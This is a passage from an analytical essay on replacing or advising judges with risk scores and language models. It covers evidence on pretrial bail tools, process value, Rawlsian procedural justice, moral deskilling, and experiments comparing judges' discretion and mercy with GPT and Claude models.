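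Results from elsewhere are less favourable to the score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), whose methods D'Amour recommends for this kind of problem, ran an experiment with the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the tool's report. Seeing the report did not make cash bail decisions detectably more accurate, and following the tool without a judge would have made them less accurate. Their measure did not hold the release rate fixed, so some of the difference may reflect how much risk the tool's recommendations allow rather than how well it predicts. A court that wants to know whether its judges improve on its score will still have to test its own judges and score.

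### The judges who did better

In the mid-Atlantic city, 10% of the judges did better than the score. This does not look like luck, because when Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in one half predicted performance in the other fairly well.

These judges are hard to identify from their backgrounds. Experience, party, race, gender and a law degree made no detectable difference, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show reliably which ones beat the score, so the researchers compared two loosely defined groups. For the same reason, a court could not simply limit the right to override to the judges who beat the score.

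Both groups of judges overrode the score about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information that the score ignores. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much. They were more willing to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though those factors did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker judges reported giving more weight to race, while the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

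The researchers also found that after weaker judges heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. Across all judges, nearly all of the drop fell on defendants who were not white. A points table scores defendants the same way regardless of recent cases, which is a large part of the argument for using one.

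The better judges also used release conditions, which the score couldn't set. They set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. Their released defendants may have stayed out of trouble because the judges picked the right people to release, or because the judges got them treatment. Angelova and colleagues suggest that treatment may explain some of these judges' success. If so, some of their apparent accuracy came from helping defendants, and a program that only chooses between jail and release would lose that benefit.

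About a third of the judges were fairer than the score, in that they had a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Judges who were more accurate than the score were more likely to be in this group.

### A recommendation without new information

A judge may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to her beliefs about the defendant, although we have so far treated following the score as agreeing with its prediction. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the prediction from the recommendation because Kentucky introduced them at different times.

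In the spring of 2011, Kentucky's pretrial officers were already scoring defendants from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and having no verified means of support added one. Judges saw only whether the result was low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law left the scoring unchanged but recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, which meant those with 13 points or fewer.

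According to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, judges let only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants go without money bail before the law took effect. Albright found that the change in policy increased these lenient decisions by 50%. The recommendation caused only part of this increase, because the law also told judges to consider the risk level, which some may have been ignoring before. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the cutoff.

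A further check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so judges learned nothing new from the risk level. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. Judges risk blame mainly for lenient mistakes, because harsh ones stay hidden. In 2018, a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who was facing drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial, and no one could tell afterwards whether the bail had been needed. Once the legislature had recommended leniency, a judge whose lenient decision went wrong could blame the legislature. The evidence fits this explanation but does not establish it, because nobody measured what the judges feared.

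In Kentucky, the recommendations kept people out of jail, but McKay notes that new recommendations in another setting increased immigration detention. A judge who follows a program's advice may not have been persuaded by it. Some judges may have agreed with the program all along but needed an excuse to act on it, and others may disagree but follow it to avoid being blamed alone.

### Discretion outside the courtroom

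Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services and found that human judgement often affects the score itself, contrary to another assumption behind the comparison between judge and score. Virginia's tool asks whether the defendant has a job, which the training defines as working twenty hours a week or being somebody's main carer. One officer told Riley that he didn't care whether the work was declared for tax, because he thought the question was about whether the person's time had some structure. A stricter colleague could give the same defendant a higher score.

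Some defendants never get a score. In Virginia, officers have to interview defendants in jail to produce one, and officers suspected that jail staff sometimes reported refusals when nobody had properly offered the interview. A public defender said that courts then hold the apparent refusal against the defendant. Tools that need no interview also leave room for judgement. Counties using the PSA in one state, for example, differed in which offences they classed as violent. Removing the judge's power to override would leave all of this discretion in place, exercised by people the public never sees.

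Overrides have a better record in child protection. Riley cites research in which caseworkers' departures from a score may have reduced racial disparities and improved accuracy. The best-known work of this kind comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the score alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced that disparity to 9%.

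Angelova and colleagues review earlier work from medicine and hiring and report mixed results. Managers who often overruled a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences between patients usually did not justify it. But as patients, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than others to follow guidelines about medicines, perhaps because they knew more. Giving radiologists a program's predictions made their decisions more accurate on average only if they also received information about the patient's circumstances.

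One plausible explanation is that overrides help when people have relevant information that the program lacks and enough time to use it. The Allegheny workers knew what the caller had said and could notice when a score looked odd for that family, whereas the bail judges had a written report and five minutes. Nobody has tested this explanation across all these settings, and the better bail judges show that some people can make good decisions from a written report.

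### Accurate about what?

Every figure in this section measures success at predicting a recorded outcome, which is not always the outcome a court cares about. Bail law is meant to stop people from evading trial, but a count of missed hearings, such as the PSA's, may include those missed because the defendant was in hospital. A program can therefore improve its measured accuracy by predicting who will be ill.

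The gap is wider for crime, because the records show arrests rather than offences. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 20 of every 100 released defendants commit an offence. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are 10% and 5%, so a program that uses people's addresses will rate the first group as twice as risky. New data will seem to confirm this as long as the police keep patrolling the same way.

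In this example the address makes the program better at predicting arrests, which raises its measured accuracy, but worse at predicting crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that this can happen whenever a program learns from a stand-in for the outcome that matters, and challenges the common advice to give a program all the data available. The PSA does not use a defendant's address, but it does count past convictions, which also begin with an arrest.

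Comparisons between judges and scores have the same problem. The mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the score at preventing violent crime, but the data counted only violent crime that led to an arrest. It would be surprising if judges who were poor at predicting arrests were excellent at predicting undetected offences, but the data cannot rule it out.

The bail judges in that city had one lawful aim, to prevent misconduct before trial, so Angelova and colleagues could measure how well they achieved it. They point out that their test does not carry over to sentencing, where the law lets a judge pursue several aims. A judge might consider what the offender deserves, what would deter others and whether prison would do more harm than good. Even perfect records of what happened later could not show that three years was the correct sentence and two years was a mistake. By 2018, courts in at least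 twenty-eight states were nevertheless using risk scores at sentencing, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Such a score may be accurate about reoffending, but reoffending is only one of the things a judge may consider when choosing a sentence.

A developer could instead train a program on the sentences that judges have passed. "Accurate" would then mean "like past judges", and a program that copied their overreactions to violent cases would score better than one that did not. Testing a language model by comparing the sentences it would pass with those of judges has the same problem.

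Another option is to have people label examples for the program to learn from, but the labels depend on what those people think they are being asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* found that people who were asked whether certain facts were present gave different labels from people who were asked whether a rule about those facts had been broken. Programs trained on the two sets of labels reached different verdicts. A program can therefore be entirely accurate about what a defendant did and still be a poor substitute for a judgement about whether it was wrong.

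## Can greater accuracy justify giving up human judgement?

Suppose a court has settled what its program should predict, and tests show that the program predicts it better than the court's magistrates do. Many people would still want a magistrate to decide, but other people would bear the consequences. In the New York simulation, the court could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no rise in missed hearings. If that estimate is roughly right, many people went to jail because a judge made the decision instead of a program, and anyone who defends leaving the decision to judges should be able to justify that to them.

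### The case for a duty to automate

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) turns this complaint into a legal proposal. She thinks that where AI outperforms people, the public should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to use it. In some cases, the law would forbid humans to intervene. Legislators have proposed many restrictions on AI, but Lobel finds almost no laws that require its use.

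Her main objection is that critics apply a double standard, listing a program's failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. A fair comparison would cover performance, how many people each can serve, how well each can explain its decisions, how easily anyone can trace its failures, how fast it improves, and who bears the consequences when it goes wrong.

The number of people served can matter more than accuracy. Some American laws entitle people to have old criminal records cleared, but leave them to do the paperwork. Lobel cites a proposal by the legal scholar Colleen Chien to have the state clear those records automatically. This would seem to sacrifice no valuable human judgement.

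Lobel also uses aviation to challenge the idea that higher stakes call for more human control. Under international rules, airliners may fly just a thousand feet above or below one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots therefore hand control to the autopilot where a small error could be disastrous.

Some of her other examples are weaker. She says the evidence shows that tools like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, but COMPAS predicted no better than online workers with little experience, and risk scores have often barely changed the number of people in jail. This weakens the example more than the principle, since a court would have no duty to use a tool that doesn't outperform its judges.

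A more serious limitation is that her argument works only when people agree on the goal. Everyone agrees that two aircraft should not collide, but people who accept the same predictions can disagree about whom to jail.

### Three views of what a procedure is worth

Someone can accept that a program makes fewer errors and still object to using it. The objection usually appeals to process value, which is whatever is good about how a decision is made, apart from whether its result is right. A hearing might have process value because the defendant gets to speak to somebody who has to listen. People disagree about how process value relates to errors.

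On the *weighing view*, the value of the process and the errors it produces both count, and enough of one can outweigh the other. A county might keep human hearings if they led to one extra error a year, but give them up if they led to a thousand.

On the *limit view*, some decisions must stay with a human however many errors a program would prevent. Some people hold this view about killing in war. Most of us already accept a similar limit on courts, which may not torture witnesses even if torture were shown to make verdicts more accurate.

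On the *means view*, hearings, reasons and appeals matter only because they catch mistakes, so nobody loses anything if a program makes fewer mistakes without them.

The means view gives automation less support when nobody can check the program's accuracy, even though it seems to be the view most favourable to automation. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American courts oversee expert agencies whose work the judges may not understand. A judge may be unable to tell whether a safety standard is correct, but can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones it made up afterwards. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but pretrial detention has a similar difficulty, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A follower of the means view therefore has a good reason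 to keep hearings and appeals in pretrial detention, at least until someone finds a better check.

Caputo also borrows from administrative law the idea that some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. By analogy, humans might need to set the thresholds for critical AI risks themselves, or closely supervise the AI that sets them. These are mostly conditions on delegation, so they are milder than the limit view.

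Defenders of a true limit have to say what justifies it, perhaps a right to be judged by another person. If magistrates made 1,200 errors in 10,000 cases and a program made one, defenders would still have to choose the magistrates. Some would say that the limit no longer applies when the difference in errors is that large. Their position is close to the weighing view but still differs from it, because smaller gains in accuracy would count for nothing.

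### Is there a right answer to be accurate about?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice, a distinction that helps to show where each view fits. *Perfect procedural justice* requires a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If a cake should be divided equally, we can let one person cut it and take the last piece. *Imperfect procedural justice* has an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but sometimes it fails. *Pure procedural justice* has no independent standard, and the result is fair because people followed a fair procedure. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets, after which any distribution of the players' money is fair.

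Adding up the PSA's points comes close to the perfect kind, because the sum has a correct answer and software reliably finds it. The means view therefore seems right here, and a defendant loses nothing when software does the arithmetic instead of a clerk.

Predicting whether the defendant will come to court is imperfect, and errors matter because there is a correct answer. But this does not settle whether the hearing also has value in itself. Many people would object to a secret trial even if it convicted exactly the right people. None of the three views is therefore ruled out.

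A program that correctly predicted every vote in an election could not replace the election, because the winner's right to office comes from people having voted. Similarly, when two patients have equal claims to a kidney and a coin flip decides between them, the winner's right to it may come from the flip. Greater accuracy can't justify automating these procedures, because there is no right answer independent of the procedure for a program to predict.

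Sentencing and the choice of how much risk justifies jail are harder to classify. Rawls thought that several laws on the same subject could all be just, and that a just legislature's vote settles which one applies. He called this *quasi-pure* procedural justice. We might extend the idea to a burglar's sentence. Twenty years could be wrong whoever imposed it, while two and three years could both be acceptable until someone with the authority to do so chooses between them. A program might help a court avoid the twenty-year sentence, but greater accuracy would not give the program authority to choose between two years and three.

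### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A county handles 10,000 pretrial cases a year. Its magistrates make 1,200 errors, and a machine would make 900. An error means jailing someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, or releasing someone who would not. (No real county could count its wrongful detentions this exactly.)

Let *H* be the harm of one error, and *v* the process value of a human decision to each person. Switching to the machine prevents 300 errors but loses *v* in all 10,000 cases. On the weighing view, the county should switch only if

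300*H* > 10,000*v*, which means *v* < 0.03*H*.

This figure may be easier to judge if we imagine a patient choosing between a doctor who is wrong 12% of the time and a program that is wrong 9% of the time. A patient who knows these error rates and still chooses the doctor values a human decision at 0.03*H* or more.

Lobel cites experiments in which patients would give up better care to have a human decide, and she treats this preference as irrational. It would be irrational if it rested on an exaggerated idea of how accurate doctors are. But a patient who knows both error rates and still prefers the doctor has made no factual mistake. Calling that patient irrational requires assuming that process value is zero, which the means view holds and the weighing view denies.

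The county should also work out *v* from the hearings it actually holds, because if a fair comparison has to include real judges' errors, it should also include the quality of their hearings. A video hearing that lasts under five minutes and in which the judge asks nothing, like most hearings in the mid-Atlantic city, may have very little process value.

So far every error has counted equally. Suppose they divide like this:

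| | Magistrates | Machine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful detentions | 800 | 850 | +50 |
| Wrongful releases | 400 | 50 | −350 |
| All errors | 1,200 | 900 | −300 |

The machine makes fewer errors overall than the magistrates, but it wrongly detains 50 more people while wrongly releasing 350 fewer. If a wrongful detention does harm *D* and a wrongful release does harm *R*, the machine does more harm when 50*D* > 350*R*. So the more accurate machine is worse if a wrongful detention does more than seven times as much harm as a wrongful release, even if human hearings have no value apart from their outcomes.

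A ratio of seven is not extreme. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about guilt and punishment, so his ratio may not apply to jail before trial. But Stevenson and Mayson's median respondent thought a month in jail was as bad as an aggravated assault. If most wrongful releases lead only to a missed hearing, a ratio above seven is easy to defend.

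The machine's developer can reasonably reply that the cutoff should be changed. If the machine is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, the county may be able to set it to release more people and make fewer errors of both kinds than the magistrates do. The example therefore counts against one setting of the machine, but may not count against the machine itself. Somebody still has to choose the setting, and the total number of errors is a poor guide to that choice.

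### What the totals hide

The machine's 900 errors may include cases the magistrates would have got right. Suppose both would get the same 500 cases wrong. The machine then corrects 700 of the magistrates' 1,200 errors and makes 400 new ones. Someone jailed by one of the new errors could complain that switching to the machine sacrificed them for others.

The county could answer that, before anyone knew whose case would go wrong, the switch cut everyone's chance of an error from 12% to 9%. That is a good answer if everyone did face the same chance. But suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 defendants have no fixed address:

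| People wrongly jailed | Magistrates | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed address (2,000 people) | 160 (8%) | 425 (21%) |
| Fixed address (8,000 people) | 640 (8%) | 425 (5%) |

The switch has made wrongful detention less likely for most defendants but much more likely for those without an address, which the total of 850 wrongful detentions does not show. Defendants without an address could have predicted their higher risk and would have had good reason to refuse the switch.

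Error totals also don't show whether the same person suffers the same error repeatedly. Magistrates differ, so a defendant whom one wrongly jails may persuade another at a later review. If both magistrates rely on the same program and the defendant's file has not changed, the review is likely to repeat the mistake.

The effect is easier to calculate for jobs. If five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject only about one suitable applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same program with the same settings, they will all reject the same one in ten. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but a person rejected by all five can't turn to another of them and may have nowhere left to apply. The fifth rejection therefore does more harm than the first, so giving every error the same *H* was too simple.

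Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call this kind of risk "algorithmic monoculture". When many decision-makers use one algorithm, society can be worse off even though each of them is more accurate. They suggest that language models could create a similar monoculture of advice, depending partly on how alike the models' answers are. Buying programs from rival companies may not help much if the companies trained them on the same data.

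One remedy is to pick a program at random for each case from several that are about equally accurate. This spreads the errors around without adding to them. Courts already let chance affect whether somebody goes to jail when chance determines which judge a defendant gets, so using it to pick a program may be less objectionable than it seems.

Shared errors can, however, be easier to correct. Once somebody noticed that the county's score was penalising hospital stays, the county could fix it for every defendant at once. Correcting a false belief held by dozens of magistrates would take much longer. But somebody has to notice the error, and the five employers might never find out that they had all rejected the same people.

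### Less evil, or human moral agents?

Automation might also affect the people who stop making decisions. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, imagines systems that make far fewer harmful mistakes than people do. Moral decisions are stressful, and people who get one wrong face guilt and blame, so most would be glad to let the systems decide. They would also feel little responsibility for the results, since other people designed and approved the systems. Danaher compares their remaining role to rubber-stamping. There would be less evil in the world, but humans would be mere moral patients who no longer act as moral agents.

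Berber compares this to the old theological question of why evil exists if God is good and all-powerful. One answer, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed, is that God allows evil because free will is worth more than the harm people do with it. Anyone who accepts this answer seems to have a reason to reject the automated world. Berber doesn't try to settle the matter, and says we lack a principled way to do so.

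The comparison seems weaker than it first looks, because even if free will explains why God lets people choose evil, it doesn't follow that people should leave preventable harm alone. A bystander who stops a stabbing interferes with the attacker's choice, but few people would think this makes the world worse. Also, most errors that a pretrial program could prevent are wrong predictions about whether someone will come to court, while Plantinga was concerned with the freedom to choose between good and evil.

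Handing over some decisions does not remove a person's agency either. Berber points out that the law already requires people to leave their disputes to the courts instead of taking revenge, and that we consider this civilised. The precedent is imperfect because courts consist of people, so humans as a group still decide. But most individuals have never decided whether to jail anyone, and they are still moral agents. In the invented county, perhaps a few dozen magistrates make these decisions, and their errors affect hundreds of other people every year. If the decisions were automated, the magistrates would still make promises, raise children and judge other kinds of case.

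Berber accepts that the choice need not be all or nothing, and suggests considering each use separately. We might accept automation where it saves hundreds of lives, and refuse it where the only gain is financial. This is sensible, but it could miss a loss that builds up across many uses. Handing over bail decisions might reduce human agency very little, and so might handing over decisions about welfare claims, school places or medical triage. Someone who approved each of these on its own merits could end up with the world Berber describes without having chosen it. On the weighing view, the process value of human decisions in one field may therefore depend on how many other fields people have already automated.

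Another option is to give a human the final say, with the machine as an adviser. The human then has to decide when to defer to the machine. In the invented county, the two disagree in 1,100 cases, and the machine is right in 700 of them. A magistrate with no other information should defer every time, which makes the final say a formality. But a magistrate who could recognise the other 400 cases would reduce the county's errors to 500, far fewer than the magistrates or the machine would make alone. Recognising those cases is a skill the magistrate must have had some way to learn.

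### Does unused moral skill decay?

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) fears that automation will deprive soldiers of the chance to develop virtue. She starts from Aristotle's idea that people become virtuous through practice. A soldier who wants to do right must also see, often quickly, what a particular situation requires. People learn this by repeatedly making decisions, seeing how they turn out, and being corrected by those who are already good at it. If machines decide when to use force, soldiers will lose this practice, a result she calls *moral deskilling*.

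Keeping a human supervisor does not solve the problem. Vallor imagines a program that defends government networks and needs an officer's approval for each counterattack. To overrule it sensibly, the officer needs to know what response would be proportionate. But if programs have been making these decisions for years, the officer has never had to work that out. Training in simulators might help, though she doubts that they can reproduce the gravity of a real decision.

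She also thinks moral skill has value even if machines would make equally good decisions without it. We would regret a world in which nobody could make furniture by hand, however good the factories were, and she thinks losing moral skill would be much worse. An army whose members had lost moral skill would also find it harder to show how its violence differed from mercenaries' violence.

One possible objection is that people can learn moral judgement through study alone. The Australian National University's research plan, *TWCF Project Description*, takes this seriously but expects to reject it, on the grounds that people probably need experience to notice what is morally relevant. Machines may also be only part of the cause of deskilling. Hovd, in *Tools of war and virtue*, treats the structure of military institutions as a source of it, and Vallor herself accepts that templates and decision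 trees can replace moral thinking without any automation.

Practice may also teach people very little when they never find out whether they were right, as when a judge jails someone before trial. In the mid-Atlantic city, experience made no detectable difference to whether a judge outperformed the score, so judges in a court like that may have little predictive skill to lose. The study did not measure moral skill, such as noticing that a frightened defendant has misunderstood a question, though judges who ask no questions get little practice at that too.

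Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. Computers, for instance, relieved many office workers of filing and copying and gave them more demanding work. Since she wrote, researchers have argued about moral deskilling more than they have measured it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual and narrative work. An exception was a classroom study that found a modest link between AI and students' development, possibly because AI displaced reflection and contact with other people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno report that there is almost no research on how repeated delegation to language models affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves.

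There is better evidence that AI can sway moral judgements in the moment. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, four of whom spoke before them and gave answers that most people would reject. Others heard the answers from a recorded synthetic voice that they thought was an AI. The supposed AI influenced people less than the actors did when it gave only its answers, but about as much when it added a sentence or two of reasons.

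This shows that people will defer to a machine on moral questions, which is one way they might stop practising their own judgement. But the experiment did not test whether anyone's judgement was worse afterwards. Changing one's mind after hearing a reason is also not always a failure of judgement, although these reasons supported answers that the researchers had picked because people normally reject them.

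The lack of measurements is therefore weak evidence that moral skill survives automation. Loss of a technical skill is easier to detect, because researchers can give doctors scans with known diagnoses and count the mistakes. Tests of moral skill have no agreed correct answers, but a court could test part of it. It could give the same files to magistrates who had relied on a score for years and to magistrates who had not, and compare how often each group noticed that a defendant was in hospital on the day of a missed hearing.

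Until there is better evidence, Vallor's proposal is a reasonable precaution. She would automate decisions only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leave people plenty of practice at making judgements elsewhere. She would also use AI to point out morally important facts to soldiers and give them feedback on their decisions.

Keeping magistrates in practice can also cause harm. Suppose the invented county lets its magistrates decide 1,000 of the 10,000 cases without the machine to maintain their skills. They will make about 120 errors where the machine would have made 90, and the people who suffer the extra 30 might reasonably object to being used for practice. In the other 9,000 cases, the machine will make about 360 errors that the magistrates would have avoided. If a wrongful detention and a wrongful release count equally, the arrangement reduces harm only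 if the magistrates' overrides in those 9,000 cases correct at least 31 more errors than they introduce.

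## What do discretion and mercy add to applying a rule?

In the invented county, a magistrate's override helped only if it corrected a wrong prediction. But a magistrate can accept a prediction and still depart from the rule that goes with it, either because the rule would be unjust in that case or because she wants to spare the defendant something he deserves. A count of wrong predictions doesn't include either kind of override.

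### Equity and mercy

Aristotle explains the first kind in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but human affairs vary too much for any general rule to be right every time. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. When it is, somebody should correct it by deciding as the lawmakers would have if they had known the facts. Aristotle calls this *epieikeia*, usually translated as "equity", and compares it to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone.

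His *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law against wounding with an iron instrument. A man who hits somebody while wearing a ring has technically broken it, although its makers were thinking of weapons. Similarly, a county might order that anyone who missed a hearing in the past year must stay in jail. Its officials wanted to hold people who run away, and did not think of somebody who missed a hearing while in the hospital. A judge who releases the thirty-year-old does what the officials would have wanted.

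Mercy means treating someone less severely than justice permits. Suppose a burglar planned his crime carefully, has no excuse and deserves three years in prison. His mother has a few weeks to live, and the judge suspends the sentence so that he can look after her. The judge is choosing to impose less than the burglar deserves, rather than correcting a rule that failed to anticipate his case, since lawmakers know that offenders have families.

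The difference matters most when a court refuses to be lenient. A court that jails the thirty-year-old under the county's rule treats the defendant unjustly. The burglar may be heartbroken if he is sent to prison, but he cannot say that the court owed him anything else. The line is not always this clear, because if a dying mother is a good reason to spare one burglar, the next burglar with a dying mother will say that justice requires the same for him.

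Equity and mercy both need discretion, but discretion also allows a judge to favour somebody for a bad reason. Several experiments have compared how judges and language models behave when they have discretion.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one legal issue. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case, which differed in whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether a precedent (an earlier decision on the same point) supported the lower court.

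The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent, which was weak, had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention those characteristics.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal and compared its decisions with those of the judges and law students in the experiment.

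| Who decided | Did precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | Not detectably | Yes |
| Law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No |

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and they lightly edited, concludes that this formalism is "deeply embedded in its architecture". A few failed prompts on one model don't show that, because GPT-4o might have learned the habit late in its training, and other training might remove it.

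Only about eight judges saw each version (Spamann and Klöhn count 32 judges in total, Posner and Saran 31), so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. A larger experiment makes the finding about precedent more credible. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) reports that 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal, with precedents that ran against the defendant, for the defendant, or strongly for the defendant, and precedent again had no clear effect.

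### A perfect score

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case in which the court has to work out which jurisdiction's law applies. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer 100% of the time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. Choosing at random between two laws would score about 50%. Posner said in a lecture that the judges also made occasional factual or legal errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

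The judges' 48% rate of departure from the law may reflect equity or mercy, but the figure alone doesn't show that. Posner and Saran count every departure as an error, though they allow that some may be legitimate. In some versions of the case the law was a standard, which leaves room for judgement, and in others it was a rule, which leaves much less. For example, a rule might tell the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, and a standard might tell it to apply the law of the place most closely connected with the accident.

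If the judges were mainly using the discretion that a standard gives them, they should have departed from the law much less often under a rule. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports the original experiment with 61 federal judges, which found at best weak evidence of this and no evidence that the judges favoured the more sympathetic side, as merciful judges might have done. The judges may have had some other idea of fairness, but a simpler explanation is that the question was technical and many of them got it wrong in the 50 minutes they had.

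GPT-5's score is therefore good evidence that it can apply a difficult legal test better than a busy judge. We can learn little from it about equity, because nobody designed the case so that correctly applying the law would produce an unjust result.

### Sentences close to the average

Sentencing gives judges more discretion than most legal questions do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compared the sentences that 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by GPT, Gemini and Claude. Some prompts contained only the case, while others added worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were.

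Perry and colleagues accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they treat the average as a minimal standard. They argue that models which do better by this standard are closer to any plausible correct answer, and so may be more accurate than judges. This doesn't follow. Suppose five judges give the same offender 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always says 8 years is only 2 years away, so it does better than the judges by this standard, even though it is always harsher than their average. If the correct sentence is 4 years, the model is off by 4 years, and the judges are off by 2.8 years on average.

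The judges in the study all read the same two files, however, so the differences between their sentences cannot have come from differences between offenders. An offender who gets ten years from one judge and would have got two from another has not benefited from anybody's close attention to his circumstances. Even if the second judge was being merciful and mercy is optional, eight years is a lot to leave to which judge hears the case.

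With only two cases, the study also cannot show whether the models would detect when an unusual fact calls for an unusual sentence. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing this by comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case. The models mostly applied whichever of the two they were told to follow and disregarded the other.

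Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, which is another reason to doubt that formalism is fixed in their architecture. Aristotle's judge has to weigh justice against the law unprompted. The models did not do this, although they could evidently decide by justice when told to.

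### Wisdom or bias?

Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would not, and in the war crimes experiment GPT-4o decided like a student. On this reading, experience has taught judges to depart from rules when they give a bad result, while beginners follow the rules because they can't yet recognize those cases. The judges' silence about sympathy need not count against them. Judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards the parties, as *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes, so a judge who had a good reason to act on sympathy might not state it. Posner adds that language models learn from published opinions, which give the official account of how judges decide. The models may therefore have learned to decide cases the way judges say they do.

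On the other reading, the judges were biased. The briefs concerned an issue of law, and it is hard to see how a defendant's likeable character could be relevant to that. It might justify a shorter sentence, but it doesn't make the defendant less guilty. Nobody can challenge a judge's reasons on appeal if the judge leaves them unstated. Experience alone is also weak evidence of good judgment, since it made no detectable difference to whether the mid-Atlantic bail judges improved on their risk score.

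The second reading fits the war crimes case somewhat better, because the experimenters chose characteristics that were supposed to be legally irrelevant. But they had no independent measure of whether each judge decided correctly, so the results could reflect wisdom in some judges and bias in others.

A better experiment would vary the case in a way that separates the two. The judges might apply the county's rule about missed hearings to three versions of the same file:

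| Version of the file | Wise judge | Judge swayed by liking | Strict rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hearing, no excuse | Jails | Jails | Jails |
| Missed hearing, in hospital | Releases | Jails | Jails |
| Missed hearing, no excuse, very likeable | Jails | Releases | Jails |

The people who wrote the rule, or an independent panel, would have to say beforehand which version the rule was never meant to cover. Otherwise the researchers would be grading judges by their own opinions. Afterwards, the researchers could usefully show judges the first and third files side by side and ask whether they stand by treating the two differently. Judges who can defend the difference in public have some claim to wisdom that judges embarrassed by it probably lack.

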